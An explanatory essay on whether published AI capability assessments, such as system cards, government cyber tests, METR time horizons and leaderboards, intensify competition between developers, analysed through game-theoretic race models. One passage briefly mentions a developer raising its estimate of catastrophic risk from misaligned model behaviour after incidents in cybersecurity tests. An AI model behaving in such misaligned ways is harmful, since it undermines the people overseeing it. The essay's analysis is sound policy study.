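# Does publishing AI capability assessments intensify the race between developers?

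## What is published, and what a more intense race would mean

A capability assessment is any statement, based on tests, of what an AI system can do. It may be a single benchmark score (the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves) or a long report on whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish assessments of their own products, and government institutes, nonprofits and commercial testers publish others. A dangerous capability evaluation is an assessment of abilities that could cause serious harm, such as hacking or helping with weapons.

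Many people who study these companies describe their competition as a race, in which the advantage of being first or ahead may lead a developer to trade safety for speed. The worry is that published assessments intensify the race. A company that learns it has fallen behind might skip some of its own safety tests to catch up. But a company that learns its rival is weaker than it feared might slow down. It is an open question which happens more, and an awkward one because many people publish such results to make AI safer.

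### Who publishes what, and who reads it

A system card reports a developer's tests of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a typical one. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser limits in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Commentators read these cards closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the next card in the series heading by heading, from biological threats to the welfare of the model. Regulators also read the cards, since some developers now have legal duties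 to report, and rival developers presumably read them too.

Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside a government department, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December. AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all twelve runs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The readers of such reports include network defenders and journalists.

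METR, a nonprofit that tests models independently, is best known for the measure explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and record how long they take. They then run an AI agent on each task six times, fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and find the point where the curve crosses 50%. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the agent has even odds of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, not that the agent works for two hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, on which models did worse. According to Newsroom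 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the tests that the models designed for them useful. METR's work has a wide audience. *Landmark new METR report*, from 80,000 Hours, called the time horizon graph "the single most watched measure of AI progress", and METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents in September 2026.

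Leaderboards are public rankings of models. On a voting leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, people vote for the model outputs they prefer, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking. Companies choosing a model often consult leaderboards, and so do some researchers. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists, six of them students. All eight preferred voting to fixed tests and distrusted rankings, but still used rankings to narrow their choice of model. Seven relied mainly on colleagues' advice, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Eight people recruited largely through one Canadian department cannot represent the whole field, but their answers are a reason not to assume that everyone follows leaderboards.

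A composite index combines many tests into one number. Artificial Analysis (2026), a commercial tester, gives equal weight in its Intelligence Index to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Its 17 November update, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 and five points above OpenAI's previous flagship. Artificial Analysis lists prices and the cost per task beside the scores, which suits buyers, its natural readers.

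### Four parts of race intensity

Race intensity means how hard rivals push. Nobody can observe it whole, but four parts of it leave traces:

- spending, on chips, data centres and staff;
- speed of release, the time between one model and the next;
- safety effort, the precautions a developer takes at some cost to its speed;
- accepted risk, the danger a developer knowingly takes on when it trains or releases a model.

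Evidence on one of these is not evidence on the others, as speed shows. Anthropic dated its card for version 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced version 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks later. Racing may explain the short gap, but the work itself may also have become quicker. Between August and October a team from METR examined whether AI tools were accelerating research at Anthropic, and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the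 calculation includes models from other companies. Still, if a good part of the estimate is right, releases can come faster without anyone skipping a precaution.

Safety effort and accepted risk can rise together, so whether a developer looks more careful or more reckless can depend on which one is measured. OpenAI found that its Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a set of tests built to get round its safeguards, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet before the release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its own safety framework, a level it had not assigned to earlier models. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a general goal.

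Stated risk also needs careful interpretation. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and released the model. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company accepted a higher stated risk, but the estimate rose partly because of what it had learned, which is different from becoming more willing to take risks. A bigger budget is also hard to interpret without knowing how it was spent, because money can pay for safety research as well as faster development.

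### How a published result could change what rivals do

Most obviously, a published index shows developers their rank and their distance from the leader. Formal models of AI races depend on this knowledge, but in practice it is rough, because indexes can rank the same models differently. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped the index of the research group Epoch AI with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

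Publication can also show that something is possible, even if it doesn't reveal the method. A developer that doubted whether a model could break into a well-designed network unaided has no reason to doubt it after the Zero Energy result, and can fund similar work with less fear that it will fail. This would be an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading true information. Anthropic seems to take some version of the concern seriously. It had the right to redact METR's assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Any company has commercial reasons for secrecy, so the redactions are weak evidence of what rivals would have done with the material. The main finding, a rough doubling of pace, still came out, and that is what matters to a rival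 unsure whether such a speed-up is possible.

Rivals may also push harder when a published score teaches them nothing new, because customers, investors and possible recruits are looking at the ranking. The language around the tests suggests this kind of competition. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra "takes the crown". Even a safety test can become a contest. In spring 2026 AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had passed 71.4% of its hardest hacking tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. ProPakistani (2026) ran the headline *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test*. Investors also get such information from stock-market filings. Anthropic stated in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration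 (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Published rankings also encourage developers to optimize for the scores themselves. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with hidden questions to prevent gaming, and by October such tests made up 60% of its index. Even without gaming, a high score may not mean that a model is useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. A developer that works to raise its ranking may therefore be improving something other than the abilities that make AI dangerous, which would make this kind of competition wasteful but somewhat less alarming.

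Publication may also slow the race. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to report safety tests could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety, because outsiders could then check their claims. They argue from incentives and do not measure the effect. Under their proposal, developers would share details of training only with governments, but would share evidence of dangerous abilities with governments, independent experts and any rival developer that reports its own.

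### What publication adds

Rivals would learn a good deal about one another even if nobody published assessments. They can buy access to a competitor's model and run their own tests. They also hire one another's staff, hear leaks and read advertisements. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, Anthropic told customers that its new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The effect of publication is therefore limited to what it adds to these sources.

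Publishing assessments of models already on sale may add little to what rivals can find out themselves. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and typically needs at least one or two weeks to measure it. A well-staffed rival could have its own estimate by then. The published figure saves the rival some work and gives it a common yardstick and the knowledge that everyone else has seen the same number.

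Publishing an assessment tells competitors more when they cannot run the test themselves. AISI tested the Astra models with safeguards off, in a version ordinary customers cannot buy. OpenAI's statement about the Critical level concerned a future model. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on results from unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the assessment's main chart and inferred that two of the unnamed models were variants of public ones, with a gap worth about three weeks of progress. That inference may be wrong, but a competitor's analysts could draw it from the same chart, and a mistaken belief about a rival can change a company's plans as easily as a correct one.

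In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, are building models with strong hacking abilities, and Birch has planned eight weeks of safety testing before its next release. Alder releases its model, and an independent tester publishes a score of 80 for it. Birch knows that its own model stands at 70 and cuts its safety testing to four weeks. The published score may not explain the whole cut, because Birch might have shortened its testing in response to the release alone. To isolate the score's effect, one would have to compare those four weeks with the time Birch would have spent on testing if Alder had released its model but no score had been published.

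Now suppose Alder releases the same model but no score is published. Birch's engineers buy access, try the model and estimate its score at between 75 and 90, and Birch cuts its testing to five weeks. In that case, publication caused one week of the actual cut, and the model's release caused the other three. Or suppose the engineers can't estimate the score precisely, so they assume the highest plausible one, and Birch cuts its testing to two weeks. Then the published score preserved two weeks of testing, even though an observer would have seen safety effort fall just after publication.

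The evidence has to be indirect, because nobody can observe the same two companies both with and without published assessments. It includes theoretical models of how rational rivals would behave with and without knowledge of each other's capability, experiments in which volunteers compete, and records of older contests over weapons, patents, drugs and prediction prizes. The evidence on AI itself consists of how developers act when rankings change, a 2026 case in which results were published while the model stayed restricted, and the judgement of specialists.

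## Theory: when knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk

The best-known argument that publication could do harm rests on a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. The danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even as they learn more about their own. The abstract of the 2016 journal version includes a caveat about whether the results would "persist in more realistic models".

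People still cite the conclusion, usually without the caveat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, says the model shows that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely, which is only partly right. In the model, teams that know no one's capabilities, not even their own, are never worse off than better-informed ones. But once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can either raise or lower the risk.

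### How the race works

The model has n teams. Each has a capability, c, which is roughly how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who reuse the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, take c to reflect a team's talent, money and other resources. Each team's c is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and is independent of the other teams' values. Each team then chooses its safety effort, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

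Only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 10, teams typically differ in skill by several points, so dropping all precautions seldom changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, a weak team that takes no precautions can easily beat a strong, careful one. As µ approaches 0, the teams take no precautions.

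Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. They considered three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (no information), only their own (private information) or everyone's (public information).

### What teams do in each case

With no information, every team chooses the same safety effort s, because none has a reason to differ, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety effort by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won anyway in a share 1/n of races, and in those it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). The teams are cautious because they can't tell whether they are behind,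 and a team that reduces safety may be adding risk to a race it would have won anyway.

With private information, a team's safety effort depends on its own capability, x. For two teams, it is x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. A strong team expects to win, so it has a lot to lose from causing a disaster. A weak team expects to lose, so its precautions will probably never matter and it takes fewer of them. The most capable team still wins, because safety effort rises more slowly than capability. The winner is therefore dangerous only when it is weak and all the other teams are even weaker.

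With public information, the leader's safety effort depends on the gap between the top two teams, which Armstrong and colleagues write as Δ. If the leader chooses safety effort s, the laggard can overtake it only by dropping its own safety effort below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses a safety effort of 1 if the gap is larger than e, and otherwise Δ/e, which falls as its lead shrinks.

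To get the total risk, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the winner's chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What teams know | Winner's safety effort (at most 1) | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ is below en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
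| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ is below e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

### The numbers for two teams

For two bitter rivals with e = 1 and µ = 2, safety effort with no information is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so the risk is 0. With private information, en − e + 1 is 2, and the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²) = 4/12, or 33%. With public information, the risk is 1 − 2/(1 × 3) + (2 − 1)³/(1 × 3 × 2²) = 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, or 42%. If these teams already know their own capabilities, showing them each other's raises the risk by 1/12, or about eight percentage points.

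Suppose instead that the rivals are less hostile and corner-cutting is more rewarding, with e = 0.5 and µ = 1. With no information, safety effort is 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, and the risk is again 0. With private information, en − e + 1 is 1.5, and the risk is 1 − (2 × 1)/(3 × 1.5) = 0.56, or 56%. With public information, the risk is 1 − 1/(0.5 × 3) = 1/3, plus 0.5³/(0.5 × 3 × 1²) = 1/12, which is again 42%. This time, publishing the private information lowers the risk by 14 points.

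The public risk is the same in both examples because it depends only on the ratio of µ to e, which is 2 in each. The private risk differs because when µ is only 1, even the best possible team is too weak to feel secure, so teams that can't see one another's capabilities take large risks. Some of them would take smaller risks if they could see that they had a comfortable lead.

The same formulas give very different answers for other values:

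| Teams | e | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

With two teams and e = 1, publication does not lower the risk at any value of µ. At e = 0.5, it lowers the risk only when µ is below about 1.67. So in the model, publication tends to lower the risk when the race is already very dangerous and raise it when teams would otherwise have been fairly careful.

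Armstrong and colleagues explain why the harm persists at high µ. The chance of a disaster shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ when information is private, because every team must be weak, but only in proportion to 1/µ when it is public, because the second team need only be close behind the first. The last row of the table shows that the two risks can differ widely with five teams. At least one team is likely to be strong, which makes the private case safer, but another is also likely to be close behind. Since more than two companies now build advanced AI, that row deserves at least as much attention as the two-team examples people usually discuss.

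### Close races and lopsided ones

Publication can change the risk in a particular race by much more than it changes the average over all possible races. Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented developers from the earlier example, have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If each knows only its own capability, Alder chooses a safety effort of 1.9/2 = 0.95, and the risk is 5%. If both capabilities are public, Alder chooses a safety effort of only 0.1, because its lead is 0.1, and the risk is 90%.

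Suppose instead that Alder's capability is 1.2 and Birch's is 0.2. When Alder knows only that its own capability is middling, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk. Once it learns that Birch is one point behind, it takes every precaution, and the risk falls to 0.

The two formulas for safety effort imply that, in a two-team race, publication makes the leader more careful only if the laggard's capability is less than the leader's divided by 1 + e. For bitter rivals, that means less than half. A leader with a capability of 1 + e or more already takes full precautions when it knows only its own level, so publication can't make it more careful and may make it less so.

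This matters because the leading developers seem to be close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models was shrinking, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed. Nobody knows how to convert benchmark scores into the theoretical model's units, so this finding can't be used to set Δ. But if the theoretical model is roughly right, publishing rankings is a bad idea when developers are close together.

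### Which step does publication correspond to?

Developers test their own models, as their system cards show, and would go on doing so if every outside institute and leaderboard closed. If evaluators published nothing, the result would therefore be the private-information case, not the no-information case. For the two bitter rivals, publication raises the risk from 33% to 42%, but the earlier rise from 0 to 33% would have happened without it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which extends the model to states developing dangerous military technology, also treats private information as the more realistic case and no information as a lower limit on what competitors know.

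Armstrong and colleagues took the no-information case seriously because, they argued, people and organisations in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capability. They knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Some of this ignorance surely remains. A developer knows how its model scored on a set of hacking tasks, but not how many months of work separate it from winning the race, or even what winning would consist of.

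Evaluators can tell a developer how capable its own model is without publishing the results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about what those models could do. METR prepared private reports as well as the public one. A developer that reads only a private report on its own model may learn about that model's capabilities, but it learns nothing about its rivals.

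In the model, even this private learning is harmful, or at best harmless. This is the least convincing of the results. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the model, objected that a lab's safety effort can change radically over time, and may rise a lot if its leaders come to believe that their work poses an existential risk. The model excludes such a discovery because its teams already know exactly how likely each level of precaution is to end in disaster, and capability is only an advantage in the race. In reality, a developer may run a dangerous capability evaluation to find out how dangerous its AI is, and then choose precautions accordingly. The commenter regarded the result about rivals' capabilities as a separate matter, and the objection does not undermine it.

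Published evaluations also differ from the model's measure of capability, c, which is the speed a team could reach without precautions. Evaluators test finished AI systems, whose developers have already taken or skipped precautions, so the results are closer to the score, c − s. A rival can't tell from an impressive result how much of it came from talent and computing power and how much from skipping precautions. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is nearer to c, because it concerns the pace of future work.

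Developers already know something about their rivals' capabilities, so publishing assessments mostly makes that knowledge more precise. Comparing the case where capabilities are private with the case where they are public therefore probably overstates the effect of publication, whether good or bad.

### How far the assumptions hold

The teams in the model choose their safety effort once, all at the same time, and can't revise it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium in stages, each cutting its precautions further as the others do the same, but they calculate only the end point. Real developers release new models every few months and can react to what a rival did last time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that questions of observation and coordination over time do not arise in a race with only one move. A team can't slow down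 in the hope that its rival will notice and do likewise. The model therefore leaves out one of the main ways openness might help, which later models include.

The public case also requires exact knowledge. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety effort of 0.1, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2, so a small mistake about the gap can double or halve the precautions. Published assessments are far less precise than this, and the leading indexes rank different models first. If two developers disagree about which of them is leading, the public case doesn't apply to them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest uncertain information as a possible refinement of their model. It would probably make the results less extreme in both directions, since a developer unsure of its lead can neither relax completely nor know that a rival is right behind it.

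The model treats each developer's capability as fixed. Developers in it don't become more capable by reading about a rival, give up after seeing how far behind they are, or raise more money because of a good ranking. If a published result helps a laggard catch up by showing that something is possible, the gap shrinks and the leader puts less effort into safety. The formulas don't include this effect.

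Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treats such narrowing as a central danger of openness, though mainly of openness about source code and scientific methods. If developers share their algorithms, more of them end up near the front, and a leader loses the option of pausing. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is ready. In a tight race, a team that spends those six months may lose its lead to a less careful one. Precautions that make an AI slower or less capable carry the same risk. However, Bostrom expects openness about capabilities alone to have a "mixed effect". It would help society oversee AI and adapt to it, and would make the race worse only "in some models".

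The danger of public information depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. Under that assumption, a laggard can take the whole prize by giving up slightly more safety than the leader, so a close race is very dangerous when everyone can see that it is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because research depends partly on luck and a team with a lower score sometimes gets there first. When luck matters more, a laggard gains less by cutting its precautions, and public information can be safer than private information.

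Finally, the teams choose only their safety effort. Of the four parts of race intensity, the model covers safety effort and accepted risk, and it treats them as a single quantity because the risk a winner accepts is 1 − s. In practice the two can rise together, as they may have done with OpenAI's Astra. The model omits the other two parts, spending and speed of release, so no team can hire more researchers, buy more chips or bring forward a launch, except by cutting its precautions. Bova and colleagues list other things competitors do that the model leaves out, including advertising, lobbying, collaborating and disclosing information.

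More recent theory fills some of these gaps. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms choose their speed of development at every moment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an industry splits into more firms, more of a fixed pool of resources goes to speed. But the 2013 model doesn't show whether leaderboards make companies spend more or release sooner, even if every other assumption in it is sound. It also provides no evidence that people would behave as its equilibrium requires, which experiments can test.

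### Secrecy and trust

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep what they know secret when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They added in a footnote that such secrecy can interfere with building trust, making agreements harder to reach. Agreements matter because they could let teams escape the equilibrium and settle on more precautions than any of them would take alone.

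The model represents trust through enmity, and lower enmity reduces the risk whenever the risk is above zero. For two teams with µ = 3 and e = 0.5, the risk is 8% if capabilities are private and 16% if they are published. If publishing created enough goodwill to halve enmity to 0.25, the risk with public information would fall to 8%, the same as with secrecy at the original enmity. A moderate change in how rivals feel about one another can therefore matter as much as what they know about each other's capabilities. However, no one has measured how publication affects enmity between AI developers, and a public ranking might well increase it.

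Some ways to lower enmity don't depend on publishing anything. Armstrong and colleagues mention joint projects and shared technology. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner keeps less, a developer loses less by not winning, which has the same effect in the equations as lower enmity.

The model's fame may also do harm. EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference entry on a site for people interested in effective altruism, warns that if developers widely believe ignorance is safer, they may adopt a culture of secrecy that hinders trust. A developer that already prefers secrecy for commercial reasons would find the 2013 abstract convenient to cite and could easily ignore the footnote.

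## Theory: when public information lowers the risk

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the two-team version of this model, so the weaker team sometimes wins. When luck matters enough, teams that can see each other's capabilities are safer on average than teams that can't.

### Adding luck

As before, each competitor has a capability x and chooses a safety effort s. Its performance, k = x − s, is the earlier model's score. Competitor i beats competitor j with probability

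exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, or how surely a small lead in performance wins. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A performance edge of 0.1 wins 55% of the time at m = 2, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. The payoffs, including enmity e (which the paper writes η), stay the same.

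Luck makes corner-cutting less rewarding. Suppose two developers are level and both know it. If one lowers its safety effort by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by m × ε/4. Winning is worth e × s more than losing, so it gains m × ε × e × s/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. Level rivals with e = 1 would take no precautions without luck, but with it they take a tenth of full precautions at m = 20, half at m = 4 and all of them at m = 2.

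The same calculation works for rivals that are close but not level. In the last section, Alder and Birch had capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, with e = 1. If both capabilities are public, luck changes their behaviour as follows:

| Decisiveness, m | How often an edge of 0.1 wins | Alder's safety effort | Birch's safety effort | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No luck | 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 90% |
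| 20 | 88% | 0.14 | 0.08 | 88% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.44 | 0.37 | 59% |
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0.95 | 2% |

Even at m = 5, publication would be a mistake for this pair, because both developers are strong and would take nearly full precautions if each knew only its own strength. But publication may help other pairs. With public information, safety effort depends on the gap between the rivals and not on how strong they are, so two evenly matched developers take the same precautions whether both are weak or both are strong. A weak developer that doesn't know its rival's strength tends to take few precautions.

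### When publication helps on average

In the model, rivals may learn from publication that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and riskier after that. As in the 2013 model, competitors that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, are never worse off than those with private information.

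In a forum post about the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argued that this could explain why leading AI companies publish capability results and still invest in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. If progress is even moderately uncertain, a company gains too little from cutting corners to justify the danger. That may be right, but companies also publish to attract customers and invest in safety for reasons that neither model includes, so their behaviour is weak evidence about m.

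At the other extreme, with no luck at all, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in the plotted case, whether capabilities are private or public. Private risk always rises with m, so it is below 49.5% whenever there is some luck. Public risk climbs steeply and then falls slightly once m passes about 20. In this case, publication raises the risk only in races that are quite decisive but still involve some luck. When µ is larger, publication can raise the risk even without luck, as it did for the two bitter rivals with µ = 2.

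The paper states that, without luck, public information is riskier when µ exceeds [(e + 1)³ + e²]/(3e), but this formula is wrong. At e = 0.9 it gives a threshold of 2.84, while the 2013 formulas give about 1.44. Replacing the cube with a square corrects the condition, but only where µ is at least 1 + e.

### Why luck helps more when rivals can see each other

Suppose a developer that knows its rival is level considers cutting its safety effort by 0.01. At m = 20, the cut raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. At m = 10, where luck in this sense plays twice as large a role, the cut adds only 2.5 points, so the incentive to make it is half as strong.

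If the developer knows only that its rival's performance is equally likely to be anywhere within half a point of its own, the same cut raises its chance of winning by about one point, whether m is 20 or 10. At m = 20, most possible rivals are so far ahead or behind that a small cut would make no difference. At m = 10, a small cut matters less against an evenly matched rival but matters against more of the others, so the overall effect is nearly the same.

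As decisiveness (m) falls, safety therefore rises quickly among close rivals that know each other's capabilities, and slowly among rivals that don't. Private information is safer when m is high and µ is large enough, but safety then improves less as luck plays a larger role. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated race in which µ is 1 and one competitor's capability is fixed at 0.5. With public information, the race is most dangerous when the other competitor's capability is also 0.5, and the winner's expected safety rises rapidly as m falls. Expected safety changes much more slowly with private information.

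These results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. That is doubtful for AI, since companies that are behind also release models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster as well, the race became more dangerous under all three kinds of information. Each competitor bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful. Weaker competitors also have a reason to take more precautions, because their choices now matter even if they lose, but this doesn't make up for the general decline in precautions.

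### A leader has to know that it leads

A company with a comfortable lead has time for months of safety work, but it has to know about the lead to use that time. If its rivals are secretive, it may assume that they are at least as advanced as it is, and hurry. In the earlier lopsided example, Alder took full precautions only after it learned how weak Birch was.

This is an argument for publishing what rivals' systems can do, but not how the rivals built them. A company could keep its methods secret and still let an independent tester report its capabilities. The leader would then learn the size of its lead without showing the laggard how to catch up. A capability result can still help the laggard, though, by showing that something is possible.

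Reassurance also requires credible evidence. A laggard may exaggerate its abilities to impress customers or investors, and if the leader believes those claims, it will hurry for no reason. Independent testing reduces that problem. But a rival whose public model scores poorly may have a much stronger one it hasn't released, so even an accurate leaderboard may do little to reassure a leader that worries about hidden models.

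### How laggards respond

In the models so far, a laggard that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard's incentive to gamble depends on how far behind it is. In their model, two states build up technical knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both.

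If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the race is safer than it would be if the laggard caught up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is within reach of winning, it takes chances it would not take if the two were level. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner slightly too far behind to win fairly, who is therefore tempted to take a shortcut. This result conflicts with the 2013 model, in which the smallest gaps are the most dangerous.

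Each side in this model always sees the other's level of knowledge, so the model does not compare openness with secrecy. But it suggests that news of a moderate gap could be harmful. A ranking that shows a determined rival a few months behind in second place could encourage the kind of gamble that a ranking with a bigger gap, or no gap, would discourage.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because competitors become more willing to use it. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both sides use their most powerful versions if each use has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above that level the laggard may hold back, and above about 20% the leader may too. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities that convinced both sides that a system was riskier than they had thought could therefore make them more careful, and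 a reassuring one could make them less careful. The model doesn't include this kind of learning, because its competitors know the risks from the start.

Progress reports can also affect how hard a laggard tries. An earlier draft of the Emery-Xu paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, describes a 2019 model by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir in which laggards that don't know their rivals' progress work harder than those that know they are behind. The published version instead cites this work for the claim that showing something is possible can increase competition. So the organiser of an innovation contest who wanted as much effort as possible might announce early breakthroughs and hide the ranking. Someone who wanted a calmer AI race would have reason to hide the breakthroughs and publish the ranking. Published AI assessments, such as AISI's result on Zero Energy, usually reveal both what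 is possible and who achieved it.

### Pacts and promises

Rivals might use information about the gap between them to negotiate. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The arrangement resembles the treaty under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that give up nuclear weapons. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close has too good a chance of winning to accept, and the leader has no reason to keep sharing with one so far behind that it can't threaten to resume the race.

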